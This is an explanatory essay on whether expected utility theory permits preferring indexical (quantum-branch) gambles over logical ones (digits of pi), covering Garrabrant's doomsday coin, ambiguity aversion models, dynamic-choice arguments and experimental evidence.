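# Risk attitudes toward logical and indexical uncertainty under expected utility theory

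## What is the difference between an indexical gamble and a logical one?

Expected utility theory has an agent weigh the value of each possible outcome by its probability. The agent may be uncertain because it has not done a piece of arithmetic, which is a case of logical uncertainty. Or it may know everything about the world at large and still not know which of several places in that world is its own. Philosophers call this indexical uncertainty, after words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who utters them. They disagree about whether a rational agent may prefer to bet on one kind of uncertainty over the other when the chances and the payoffs are the same.

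The mathematician Scott Garrabrant illustrated the contrast in 2014 with two cases. In one, someone fires a photon at a half-silvered mirror, which reflects half the light that hits it and lets the rest through. In the other, someone computes the trillionth decimal digit of pi and checks whether it is odd or even. In both cases, Garrabrant gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 before the result is known. The comparison is slightly older than his version. The online essay *Another problem with quantum measure* links to a November 2013 comment on a piece called "Quantum versus logical bombs".

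### Two routes to one half

The photon's probability of one half comes from quantum theory, which gives reflection and passage equal weight, and long runs of photons split about evenly. The digit of pi has been odd or even all along, so the agent assigns it a probability of one half only because five of the ten digits are odd and the agent has no reason to favour any of them. Counts of up to the first trillion digits, reproduced by the online encyclopedia MathWorld, show no statistically significant departure from equal frequencies, although nobody has proved that pi is "normal" (roughly, that every string of digits turns up as often as it would in a random sequence).

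Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that logic or calculation already settles. The reference entry *Logical Uncertainty* describes it as uncertainty about computations and gives the example of the googolth digit of pi (a googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros). Textbook probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. This agent would give "the digit is odd" a probability of 0 or 1 rather than 1/2.

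Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about which person or copy one is, or which time or branch one is in, within a world where all of them are real. The photon's probability of one half is indexical only under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory, on which both results occur, each in its own branch of the world. Someone who accepts this interpretation knows that the photon will reflect in some branches and pass through in the others, but she can still be uncertain which branch she is in. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, place this uncertainty in the interval after the branches have separated and before the observer has registered the result. During that interval, the observers in each branch have the same evidence, so none of them can tell which branch is hers.

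If only one branch is real, the photon does not have this feature. It either reflects or passes through for everybody, so a bet on it leaves the world with the same two possible futures as a bet on the digit.

### The doomsday device

Garrabrant motivates the distinction with a thought experiment in which a machine flips a coin, destroys the Earth on heads, and does nothing on tails. Should one want the coin to be logical or indexical? He expects most people to choose the indexical coin, because it feels safer for the world to go on in half of the universes than to risk losing it in all of them. He thinks this feeling reflects a true difference in preferences rather than a bias, since destroying the world in every universe is "much more than twice as bad" as destroying it in half. If it were exactly twice as bad, an even chance of losing the world in every universe would be as bad as a sure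 loss in half of them, and the two coins would be equally good.

The preference also depends on a belief about physics. Suppose an agent gives the many-worlds interpretation a probability of 60 percent. A photon trigger then ends everything only if there is a single world and the photon goes the wrong way, which has a probability of 20 percent. If the trigger depends on the digit of pi instead, the probability of ending everything is 50 percent.

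One reader no longer cared which coin the machine used when the disaster was a cute puppy being kicked instead of the world ending. The preference also weakened when the destruction was painful for everyone involved, and when there was a 1 percent indexical chance that the world would carry on anyway. The reader concluded that the coins seem to differ only when one imagines all of one's copies disappearing. The reader later withdrew the comment, so it is weak evidence of anyone's considered view. Still, the variations suggest that the intuition may apply only when nothing at all is left, which would make it narrower than the preference Garrabrant states.

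The same puzzle arises without quantum theory. In another online discussion, a participant imagined humanity living on ten planets and asked whether people would prefer a logical gamble with a 9/10 chance of killing everyone or the certain destruction of nine planets. An inhabitant who does not know which planet she is on faces a 9/10 chance of death either way. The participant added that the certain option should also destroy 90 percent of the uninhabited planets, so that room for future growth shrinks in proportion. Another participant replied that planets can communicate and quantum branches cannot, which would have massive effects in the long run. That objection to the example is fair, and it shows that many other things must be held equal when comparing the two kinds of gamble.

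### Matched gambles

An indexical gamble turns out one way for some copies or branches and another way for the rest. In a logical gamble, an unknown logical fact decides the result, so it is the same for all of them. An indexical gamble and a logical one are matched when they give each copy the same chances of the same payoffs.

The doomsday device gives a matched pair of gambles, one indexical and one logical. Suppose the photon divides the branches into two groups, A and B, of equal branch weight (the number that quantum theory assigns to a branch, which plays the role of its probability). In the logical version, the device fires if the digit is odd. The surviving share, m, is the fraction of total branch weight in which the Earth survives.

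| Coin and result | Probability | Group A | Group B | Surviving share (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indexical | 1 | Earth ends | Earth survives | 1/2 |
| Logical, digit odd | 1/2 | Earth ends | Earth ends | 0 |
| Logical, digit even | 1/2 | Earth survives | Earth survives | 1 |

Under either coin, someone who does not know which group she is in has an even chance of survival, and the average of m is 1/2. The gambles therefore have the same local payoffs, meaning what one copy, or the people in one branch, receive. They differ in the world-level outcome, which is what happens in all the branches together. Half the branches always survive under the indexical coin, whereas either all or none survive under the logical coin. For an observer who could see every branch at once, the indexical coin would hardly be a gamble, because the total is certain.

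A contributor to the online discussion *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* worked through a similar case with numbers. A government must decide whether to speed up AI research in the United States. One policy carries a 98 percent chance of existential catastrophe and the other carries none, and each is equally likely to be the dangerous one. If the government decides with a coin that lands the same way in every branch, the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. If it uses a quantum coin, so that half the branches follow each policy, the chance is still 49 percent, but the chance that at least 40 percent of the branches survive rises from 50 percent to 100 percent. The contributor pointed out that the chance that at least 40 percent of the branches suffer catastrophe also rises, from about a half to near certainty, so the quantum coin rules out both the worst and the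 best world-level outcomes.

The gambles in the table differ in how the copies' outcomes are correlated. In a logical gamble, every copy's outcome depends on the same fact, so either all of them win or all of them lose. Another of Garrabrant's readers noticed that his examples assume this perfect correlation, and that the difference between the gambles seems to vanish if each flip uses its own far-off digit of pi. If a thousand planets each had a doomsday device wired to a different digit, arithmetic alone would decide what each device did, but one should still expect about five hundred planets to survive.

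Two statements are logically equivalent if each provably implies the other. "The digit is odd" and "the digit is not divisible by two" are equivalent in this sense, so an agent that had seen the proof and still paid more for a bet on one than for the same bet on the other would be making a mistake. Matched gambles on "the photon reflects" and "the digit is odd" might naturally be called "equivalent" too, but neither statement provably implies the other, and an agent that bets on both can win one and lose the other. Preferring the photon bet may be a mistake for some other reason, but it does not involve valing the same proposition at two different prices.

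The chances also have to match after accounting for who set up the bet. One reader illustrated this with a trick coin that works by rolling a die, adding 761 to the result, and checking whether the digit of pi at that position is odd. The 762nd to 767th digits of pi are all 9, so "odd" always wins, even though the bet looks like a fair mixture of physical chance and arithmetic. Garrabrant replied that an opponent can know the result of either kind of coin in advance. That seems right, so the comparison should exclude inside knowledge from both gambles.

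### Real coins

The trillionth digit of pi was a poor choice of coin even in 2014, because the Japanese computer scientist Yasumasa Kanada had set a record of about 1.24 trillion digits in 2002. One reader objected to the probability of 1/2. They remembered looking the digit up and finding a 2, and allowed a one-in-twenty chance that they were confused, so they put the probability of "odd" at about 0.05. Both probabilities can be reasonable, because logical uncertainty depends on what a particular agent has worked out or read.

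Computations of pi have gone much further since then. Yee's *y-cruncher*, the website of his program for computing pi, lists a record of 314 trillion decimal digits, which a team completed in November 2025 after 110 days on one server. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) gives the same total. StorageReview's *After the Pi Record Serving a 130 TB Dataset with Backblaze B2* (2026) describes the team's release of the files, more than 130 terabytes in all, so anyone can now check a digit in that range. Switching to another number base does little to keep a digit unknown, because a formula from 1995 yields digits of pi in base 16 without the ones before them. The record there stands at or beyond the 100 quadrillionth digit. The googolth decimal digit is a safer choice for a logical gamble, because it is about 10<sup>85</sup> times further out than the decimal record.

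Ordinary metal coins are harder to classify. In a classical deterministic world, as *Classical Many-Worlds Interpretation* (2024) explains, both the world's initial conditions and its exact state before the toss determine the result. The probability expresses a guess about which of many possible states is the actual one. This is not logical uncertainty, because no calculation could reveal the result to someone who knew neither the initial conditions nor the state before the toss. But the toss still has a single outcome, like the digit of pi.

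Under quantum theory, a coin toss may be partly indexical and partly fixed by the past, and the person tossing the coin usually cannot tell in what proportion. *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* includes another contributor's argument that the result of some throws is almost fixed when the coin leaves the hand. In a very long throw, however, the coin hits many air molecules, whose movements are largely quantum-random. These small influences accumulate until the result is close to quantum-random too, with no single moment at which the branches split.

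*Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012) makes the more radical claim that all practical uses of probability, including bets on the digits of pi, come from quantum physics. On this account, a bet on a digit is fair only if the choice of digit is uncorrelated with its value, and quantum processes remove the correlation. If so, someone who picks a position in pi on a whim may unknowingly make a partly indexical bet, because her counterparts in other branches may pick other positions and find different digits. A purely logical gamble needs a position that does not depend on the picker's whim.

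### Expected utility and risk aversion

Garrabrant's preference resembles a familiar attitude to money. Offer someone a choice between a sure $50 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. The average payoff is $50 either way, and many people take the sure sum. Expected utility theory explains this by scoring each outcome with a utility, a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

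EU = p<sub>1</sub>u(x<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>u(x<sub>2</sub>) + …

If utility rises in a straight line with money, the two options have the same expected utility. If the utility of a sum is instead its square root, the sure $50 has a utility of about 7.07, while the gamble has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. This agent would prefer any sure sum above $25 to the gamble, since the square root of 25 is 5. This utility function is concave, meaning that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. Risk aversion is a preference for a sure amount of a good over a gamble with the same average, and in expected utility theory it amounts to having a concave utility function for that good.

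The expected utility formula depends on probabilities and outcomes, not on the kind of coin. If the square-root agent counts only its own winnings as outcomes, an even chance of $100 has an expected utility of 5 whether a mirror or a digit of pi decides it. The doomsday preference appears only if outcomes include what happens in the other branches. Utility then depends on the share of branches that survive instead of on money. The indexical coin guarantees that half survive, which is like receiving a sure $50, while the logical coin gives an even chance that all or none survive.

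## Does expected utility theory allow a preference for one source of uncertainty over another?

Suppose someone thinks a bet on the photon and a bet on the digit of pi are equally likely to win her $100, but she would pay more for the bet on the photon. She has a source preference, meaning that she would rather bet on one kind of uncertainty than another when the probabilities and outcomes are the same. Nobody who maximises expected utility can have such a preference. The proof is short, but how much it rules out depends on what counts as an outcome, and several rival theories drop one of its premises.

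### The axioms

An agent could combine probabilities and utilities in many ways, so the expected utility formula needs justification. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from a few conditions on preferences between lotteries. A lottery in their sense is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as {$100, 1/2; $0, 1/2}. L ≽ M means that the agent finds L at least as good as M.

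The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the conditions as four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to have a ranking of any two lotteries. Transitivity requires that if L<sub>1</sub> ≽ L<sub>2</sub> and L<sub>2</sub> ≽ L<sub>3</sub>, then L<sub>1</sub> ≽ L<sub>3</sub>. Under continuity, whenever one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as the one in the middle. The remaining axiom, independence, matters most here:

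For all lotteries L<sub>1</sub>, L<sub>2</sub> and L<sub>3</sub>, and every probability p with 0 < p ≤ 1, L<sub>1</sub> ≽ L<sub>2</sub> if and only if {L<sub>1</sub>, p; L<sub>3</sub>, 1 − p} ≽ {L<sub>2</sub>, p; L<sub>3</sub>, 1 − p}.

In words, mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must not change which one the agent prefers. Someone who prefers a week in Rome to a week in Paris should also prefer an even chance of Rome or nothing to an even chance of Paris or nothing. An agent that satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility, with a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

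A lottery of this kind specifies outcomes and their probabilities, but not the source of the uncertainty. The bet on the photon and the bet on the digit are both {$100, 1/2; $0, 1/2}, so they are the same lottery, and the framework cannot express a preference between them. The definition of a lottery therefore rules out source preference before any of the four axioms is applied.

The statistician Leonard Savage's theory of 1954 does keep track of what decides a bet. It has states (ways the world might be), outcomes, and acts, which assign an outcome to each state. The encyclopedia's example is cracking one more egg into an omelet. If the egg is fresh, the outcome is a large omelet, and if it is rotten, the outcome is a ruined one. For the two bets on $100, four states are enough:

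| State | Bet on "reflects" | Bet on "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Photon reflects, digit odd | $100 | $100 |
| Photon reflects, digit even | $100 | $0 |
| Photon passes, digit odd | $0 | $100 |
| Photon passes, digit even | $0 | $0 |

These are now two different acts, and an agent can at least be asked to choose between them. (A logically omniscient agent would strike out two of the four states, because one of the parities is impossible. Suppose that this agent has not done the calculation and gives each state a probability of 1/4.)

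Savage's axioms resemble the earlier ones, with the sure-thing principle as the counterpart of independence. Under this principle, if two acts have the same outcomes whenever an event E does not happen, the preference between them should depend only on their outcomes when E happens. Savage derived both a utility function and a probability function from preferences that satisfy his axioms.

### Why equal distributions tie

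The expected utility of an act f is the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × u(f(s)), where P is the agent's probability function and u is its utility function. Collect the states in which f yields the same outcome x. Together they contribute u(x) times their total probability, which is the probability that f yields x. Therefore

EU(f) = Σ<sub>x</sub> P(f yields x) × u(x).

The states no longer appear in the sum. If another act g yields every outcome with the same probability as f, the sum for g has the same terms, so EU(f) = EU(g) and the agent must be indifferent between them. In the table, both bets yield $100 in two of the four states, and it makes no difference that these are not the same two states.

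A single preference never proves that someone has violated this result. A person who pays more for the bet on "reflects" may think reflection more probable than an odd digit, in which case the distributions differ. Excluding this explanation requires offering her both sides of both bets. If she prefers "reflects" to "odd" and "passes" to "even", her probabilities would need to satisfy P(reflects) > P(odd) and P(passes) > P(even). The probabilities on each side sum to 1, so adding the inequalities gives 1 > 1, and no probability function fits her choices.

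She could still reply that she has described the outcomes too coarsely. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, discusses the economist Mark Machina's case of a mother who has one treat and two children. The mother would rather toss a fair coin for the treat than give it outright to either child. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", the expected utility of the coin toss is the average of their utilities, so it cannot be higher than both. But the mother also cares about fairness, and if the outcomes include whether a child got the treat fairly, her preference is consistent with expected utility theory.

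By the same method, a bettor could treat "$100 from a photon" and "$100 from a digit" as different outcomes and give the first more utility. This makes her choices consistent with the theory, but if people may split outcomes whenever they like, no choice can ever conflict with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists John Broome, Philip Pettit and James Dreier among those who have tried to say when two outcomes that look alike should count as different. A split is easier to defend when the agent would care about the difference anyway. How the $100 arose is hardly such a difference, but the doomsday coins of the previous section leave different numbers of surviving branches, so utility over the surviving share is a more serious proposal.

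### Risk-weighted theories give the same answer

Many philosophers and economists think that equating risk aversion with a concave utility function conflates two attitudes. The encyclopedia compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to an even chance of two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but does not want to risk going without. Only the latter drinker seems to have an attitude to risk as such.

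The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility (2013) gives that attitude a function of its own. List the outcomes of an act from worst, x<sub>1</sub>, to best, x<sub>n</sub>. Then

REU(f) = u(x<sub>1</sub>) + Σ<sub>i ≥ 2</sub> r(P(f yields x<sub>i</sub> or better)) × [u(x<sub>i</sub>) − u(x<sub>i−1</sub>)].

The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the value of each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p<sup>2</sup>, a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of the improvement's value, so the agent is cautious even when every extra dollar is worth the same to it.

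Such an agent can violate independence. The economist Maurice Allais found that most people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million, but prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. No utility function produces both preferences under the expected utility formula. Buchak's formula produces both if r(p) = p<sup>2</sup> and the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. In the first pair, the chance of $5 million scores 0.02 and the chance of $1 million scores about 0.012. In the second, the certain $1 million scores 1 and the lottery scores about 0.99.

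Yet the formula depends only on an act's probabilities of doing at least as well as each outcome, and the distribution over outcomes fixes those probabilities. Two acts with the same distribution therefore have the same risk-weighted value, just as they have the same expected utility. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2019) illustrates this with two coins. The first is a fair coin with a long, even record of heads and tails. The second has either two heads or two tails, but the bettor doesn't know which. Someone with no reason to favour either possibility gives heads a probability of 1/2 on both coins. In the paper's example, Bob values money linearly but pays at most $3 for an even chance of $10. His r(1/2) is therefore 0.3 whichever coin is used, so he should pay up to $3 for a $10 bet on heads with the first coin and the same for one with the second.

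Economists call preferences of this general kind probabilistically sophisticated. *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty* (Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues, 2010) defines the term to mean that the agent has a probability function and that its choice depends only on the distribution over outcomes that each bet generates. Ordinary risk aversion, in both Buchak's form and the textbook form, is an attitude to distributions, so no degree of it can by itself make someone prefer the photon to the digit.

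### Ellsberg's urns

The best-known evidence that people care about the source of uncertainty comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiments. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportion. According to Abdellaoui and colleagues, people are usually happy to exchange a bet on black for a bet on red from the same urn, which suggests that they consider the two colours equally likely there. But they usually won't exchange a bet on the known urn for a bet on the unknown one. No probability function fits this pattern, because people prefer the known urn whether they are betting on black or on red.

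Ellsberg's other example uses a single urn and shows that common preferences violate the sure-thing principle. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people prefer a bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn to one that pays $100 if a black ball is drawn. Most also prefer a $100 bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with $100 added on yellow, so by the sure-thing principle a person who prefers red in the first pair should prefer "red or yellow" in the second.

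Economists call this source preference for known odds over unknown ones ambiguity aversion, and the idea extends easily from urns to the digits of pi. A distant digit is more like Stefánsson and Bradley's second coin than like either urn. The agent's confidence that the digit is odd is one half, but the chance that a bet on "odd" wins is already either one or zero, whereas a bet on a fair coin has a one-half chance of winning.

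Stefánsson and Bradley think that a rational person may care about this difference. In their theory, people have desires about chances as well as prizes, and someone may want chances spread evenly over the ways the world might be, so that she has some chance of winning in each. She still weighs everything by her degrees of belief, but she gives up von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumption that a 50 percent chance of a prize must be worth exactly half as much as the prize (counting no prize as zero). If this is right, it supports preferring the photon to the digit, provided that the photon has a genuine chance of one half or its branch weight serves the same purpose.

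Others, including the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, whom the encyclopedia cites, deny that such an attitude has any practical point. The bettor who insists on the fair coin doesn't expect to win more often. Whichever bet she takes, she ends up with $10 or nothing, and by then the chance she valued is gone. A defender can answer that people value many things that the final payoff doesn't reflect, such as the fairness of the mother's coin toss. It is hard to see what would settle this disagreement other than the consequences of the preference in a sequence of choices.

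### A curve between two averages

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, offer a precise theory of ambiguity aversion. Their agent does not know which probabilities are the right ones. A manager, for instance, may have asked several experts about a venture and heard a different chance of success from each. The agent evaluates an act f in three steps. For each candidate probability function π, it works out the expected utility of f in the usual way. It applies an increasing function φ to each of these numbers. Then it averages the results, weighting each candidate by its degree of belief μ that this is the right one:

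V(f) = E<sub>μ</sub>[ φ( E<sub>π</sub>[u(f)] ) ].

The curvature of u represents the agent's attitude to ordinary risk, and that of φ represents its attitude to not knowing the odds. If φ is concave, the agent is ambiguity averse. If φ is linear, the two averages combine into one and the agent maximises expected utility. With any nonlinear φ, the agent violates the reduction of compound lotteries, the rule that it should treat a two-stage gamble like the one-stage gamble obtained by multiplying out the probabilities.

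Klibanoff and colleagues were thinking of economic models and expert opinion, but their formula also applies when the candidates are the possible answers to a calculation. Suppose an agent values dollars linearly, thinks "odd" and "even" are equally likely, and uses the square root for φ. It first averages the payoffs within each logical possibility. The photon bet has an even chance of paying $100 whether the digit is odd or even, so it averages $50 in both cases. The digit bet averages $100 in one case and $0 in the other.

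| Bet | Average if odd | Average if even | Mean of the two square roots | Equally good sure sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 if the photon reflects | $50 | $50 | 7.07 | $50 |
| $100 if the digit is odd | $100 | $0 | 5 | $25 |

This agent would pay twice as much for the photon bet, although it assigns both bets an even chance of paying $100. The agent in the previous section that took the square root of its winnings used the same curve but valued both bets at $25. The only difference is that this agent applies the curve after averaging over photons and before averaging over digits.

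The size of the gap depends on φ. Klibanoff and colleagues single out the family φ(x) = −(1/α)e<sup>−αx</sup>, which represents constant ambiguity aversion. With α = 0.02, the digit bet is worth about $28. As α grows, the agent comes to care only about the worst logical possibility, and the value of the digit bet falls towards zero while the photon bet stays at $50. (If the averages in the table were outcomes in their own right, like the share of branches that survive, the same arithmetic would be plain expected utility.)

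An agent could also average in the opposite order. If it averages over digits within each photon result, applies the square root, and then averages over photon results, the digit bet is worth $50 and the photon bet $25. The formula therefore permits a preference for either bet, and averaging over digits last needs a separate justification.

One reason to treat the outer uncertainty with more caution, Klibanoff and colleagues suggest, is that the information behind it is "less hard". A guess of 20 percent that a certain expert is the best informed rests on much less evidence than a 20 percent chance in a lottery with known odds. This reason applies better to a manager's hunch than to the digits of pi. Someone who has seen the counts of the first trillion digits has excellent evidence that half of them are odd, and could be as sure of that frequency as of the photon's. Stefánsson and Bradley's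 reason seems stronger here because it does not depend on poor evidence. A bet on a single digit has a winning chance of one or zero, however much the bettor knows about digits in general.

Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later gave the model a different foundation by deriving it from preferences over acts. They also study the special case in which the agent believes that observation could reveal the right probabilities. Uncertainty about a digit that somebody will one day compute arguably fits this case.

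Two other theories describe source preference more directly. In Ergin and Gul (2009), *A theory of subjective compound lotteries*, gambles depend on different "issues", and an agent with an issue preference may prefer one gamble to another even when both yield the same probability distribution. Ergin and Gul call risk that resolves in the first stage of a two-stage gamble second-order risk. They show that aversion to uncertainty implies aversion to second-order risk. If the digit is the first stage and the photon the second, the digit bet has only second-order risk, while the photon bet has none.

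Chew and Sagi (2008), in *Small worlds*, instead divide events into self-contained collections whose members the agent can compare with one another. The agent is probabilistically sophisticated within each small world but need not be across them, because its risk aversion may differ between them. Bets on photons might form one small world and bets on digits another. An agent that values its photon winnings linearly and its digit winnings by their square root would again pay $50 for the photon bet and $25 for the digit bet, but this model does not need to put the uncertainties in an order of stages. The agent's two risk attitudes alone do not determine a price for a bet that depends on both the photon and the digit.

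### Sure losses and unwanted news

The standard objection to preferences that break the axioms is that they lead to bad sequences of choices. The simplest case is a money pump. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She starts with C, pays a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, which leaves her where she began with three pence less. The agent in the worked example is not vulnerable to this particular money pump, because it gives every bet a single number and so cannot have cyclic preferences.

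It conflicts with the sure-thing principle when the photon lands before anyone has computed the digit. Consider a ticket that pays $100 on "odd" if the photon reflects and $100 on "even" if the photon passes. Whatever the digit is, the ticket has a 50% chance of winning, so the agent values it at $50 and prefers it to a sure $40. If the photon reflects, the agent is left with a plain bet on "odd", which it values at only $25 and gladly sells for $35. If the photon passes, it sells a plain bet on "even" for the same price. Either way, the agent ends up with $35 when it could have had $40.

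The loss occurs because the two halves of the ticket hedge each other. Before the photon lands, one half wins if the digit is odd and the other wins if it is even. Afterwards, only one half still matters to the agent, so the hedge is gone. The sure-thing principle forbids an agent to give weight to this kind of hedge.

An agent that thinks ahead can avoid this loss. The textbook calls the agent above myopic because it treats each choice as though no other will follow. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would sell the ticket for $35, so it takes the $40 at the start. But it then gives up a ticket it values at $50 only because it would later sell it, and it would pay up to $10 to commit itself to keeping the ticket.

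The same ticket can also make a sophisticated agent refuse free information. Suppose the agent already owns the ticket and knows that a buyer will offer $35 once the photon has landed. If it does not look at the result, it will refuse the offer because the ticket is still worth $50 to it, but if it looks, it will sell. It would therefore pay up to $15 to keep the result hidden. Paying even $1 leaves it a dollar worse off, whatever the photon and the digit do, than if it had looked for free and kept the ticket. The textbook reports that one can build a similar trap for almost any preferences that violate the axioms.

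An expected utility maximiser never has a reason to avoid free information of this kind. It values a plan before the news at the weighted average of the plan's values after each possible piece of news, so choosing the best option after each piece cannot lower the average. The agent in the example also has no reason to avoid news about the digit, because its outer average runs over digits and φ preserves the ranking of options given any one digit. It can have a reason to avoid news about the photon, but only while the digit is unknown. If the digit is one that no computer can calculate, the news about the photon will usually come first.

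Defenders of source preference can reply, without relying on foresight, that the agent need not re-evaluate the ticket after the photon lands. It can choose the best plan at the start, which is to keep the ticket, and then follow that plan. An updateless agent does this, and no sequence of offers can leave it worse off for certain than it would have been under some other plan. The encyclopedia cites a proof by the economist Peter Hammond that agents who do not maximise expected utility must be either inconsistent over time or non-consequentialist. The updateless agent is non-consequentialist, because after the photon has reflected it still gives weight to what the ticket would have paid had the photon passed.

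Whether that is reasonable may depend on physics. If there is one world and the photon has reflected, the other half of the ticket will never pay anybody, and it is hard to see why it should still count. Under the many-worlds interpretation, the photon has also passed through the mirror in other branches, where a counterpart of the agent holds the other half. This gives the agent a reason to keep counting that half if it cares about its counterparts' winnings, but if it cares only about its own, the charge of inconsistency keeps much of its force.

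### Experiments on people

Abdellaoui and colleagues devised a way to measure source preference separately from belief. To measure a subject's beliefs, they split the possible events from one source into two parts on which she is equally willing to bet, so she gives each a probability of 1/2. Splitting the halves in the same way gives quarters, and so on. They then measure how willing she is to bet on events of a given probability. The resulting "source function" turns her probabilities into the weights she acts on. For example, if a subject values money linearly and gives an even chance a weight of 0.5 for one source and 0.4 for another, she will pay up to $50 for a bet on the first that pays $100 if she wins, and up to $40 for an equally likely bet on the second with the same prize.

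They ran two experiments, one with Ellsberg's urns and one with uncertainties from daily life, in which the prizes were 1,000 or nothing. Attitudes differed between people and, for the same person, between sources. Subjects were generally averse to uncertainty, but they were also not sensitive enough to likelihood, treating middling probabilities as closer to fifty-fifty than they were. The mixture of the two varied so much by source that someone's attitude to uncertainty about an urn is a poor guide to her attitude to uncertainty about a digit of pi.

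The preference can also reverse with the odds. In *Are decision-makers sensitive to the source of uncertainty?*, Brunette, Couture and Boun My (2024) report a laboratory experiment with 209 students who faced uncertainty about the probability of winning, the size of the prize, or both. When the probability of winning was low, a majority preferred uncertainty to known risk in all three cases. A person who avoids betting that a single digit is odd might therefore welcome a long shot, such as a bet that the next three digits are all 7.

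Armantier and Treich (2016), in *The Rich Domain of Risk*, came closer to mathematical uncertainty. In two experiments, they offered bets on simple and more complex events. Both kinds of event had objective probabilities, but those of the complex events took more work to find. Subjects behaved systematically differently towards the two kinds of bet, although the textbook view treats all known probabilities alike. Those who disliked complex bets also tended to dislike ambiguous bets and compound lotteries. This suggests that people prefer some sources of uncertainty because they value a gamble less when they find it hard to think through. That explanation does not transfer neatly to pi, because the probability that a digit is odd is as easy to find as the probability of heads in a coin toss. The hard calculation is working out whether the bet has won.

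If source preference were only a failure of calculation, people who reduce compound lotteries, meaning that they multiply out the probabilities correctly, should not have it. An earlier experiment by the economist Yoram Halevy seemed to confirm this, since the subjects who reduced compound lotteries were almost exactly those who were indifferent to ambiguity. *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, 2015) found a much weaker link. Most of its ambiguity-neutral subjects failed to reduce compound risks. Almost a quarter of the subjects who did reduce them still cared about ambiguity, and all of these came from the more quantitatively sophisticated part of the group. *Uncertainty and compound lotteries* (2022) nevertheless gives theoretical reasons to expect a tight link for agents who apply to uncertain acts the same attitudes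 they have to two-stage lotteries with known odds. The sophisticated subjects of 2015 make it hard to dismiss ambiguity aversion as bad arithmetic, though they do not show that it is rational.

No published experiment appears to have compared bets on a quantum event with bets on an unknown mathematical fact. A good experiment would offer every subject both sides of both bets, since someone who prefers betting that the photon reflects to betting that the digit is odd might simply suspect that the digit is even. The experimenters would also have to ask which subjects accept many worlds and so see the photon bet as an indexical gamble. Even then, a cash prize would test only those subjects' attitude to local payoffs. Testing the preference in the doomsday case would require hypothetical questions about outcomes for all the branches together.

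## When does maximising expected utility favour the indexical gamble?

Let u(m) be the utility of a world in which a share m of the total branch weight survives. If a photon triggers Garrabrant's doomsday device, half the branch weight survives for certain, so the indexical coin has an expected utility of u(1/2). If a digit of pi triggers it, m is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the logical coin has an expected utility of ½u(0) + ½u(1). The agent prefers the indexical coin exactly when

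u(1/2) > ½u(0) + ½u(1).

Garrabrant's remark that losing every universe is more than twice as bad as losing half states the same condition. Losing everything costs u(1) − u(0), and losing half costs u(1) − u(1/2). The first cost is more than twice the second when

u(1) − u(0) > 2[u(1) − u(1/2)],

and rearranging the terms gives the inequality above. One of his readers saw this at once and commented that a utility function that is not linear in the number of surviving universes easily explains the preference. The function must also curve in the right direction, since some nonlinear functions favour the logical coin.

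Garrabrant wrote "much more than twice as bad", and the size of the ratio matters. The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so we can set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. If losing everything is k times as bad as losing half, then u(1/2) = 1 − 1/k. A logical gamble that saves every branch with probability q has an expected utility of q, so the agent finds it exactly as good as saving half the branches for certain when q = u(1/2). Someone who thinks total loss is ten times as bad as losing half has u(1/2) = 0.9, so she would choose the photon device over a digit device that spared the world with a probability of 89 percent.

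### Four utility functions

Expected utility theory does not determine how u should depend on m. The table compares four possibilities. Its last two columns give the logical chance of total survival that is as good as the indexical coin, and the guaranteed share of survivors that is as good as the logical coin.

| u(m) | Indexical coin | Logical coin | Logical chance as good as the indexical coin | Sure share as good as the logical coin |
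|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| √m | 0.707 | 0.5 | 70.7% | 25% |
| 1 if any branch survives, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 100% | none |
| m² | 0.25 | 0.5 | 25% | 70.7% |

If u is linear, each unit of branch weight counts the same whatever happens in the other branches, so the agent is indifferent between the coins. There are arguments from physics and ethics that everyone's u should be linear, but none of the axioms of expected utility theory requires it.

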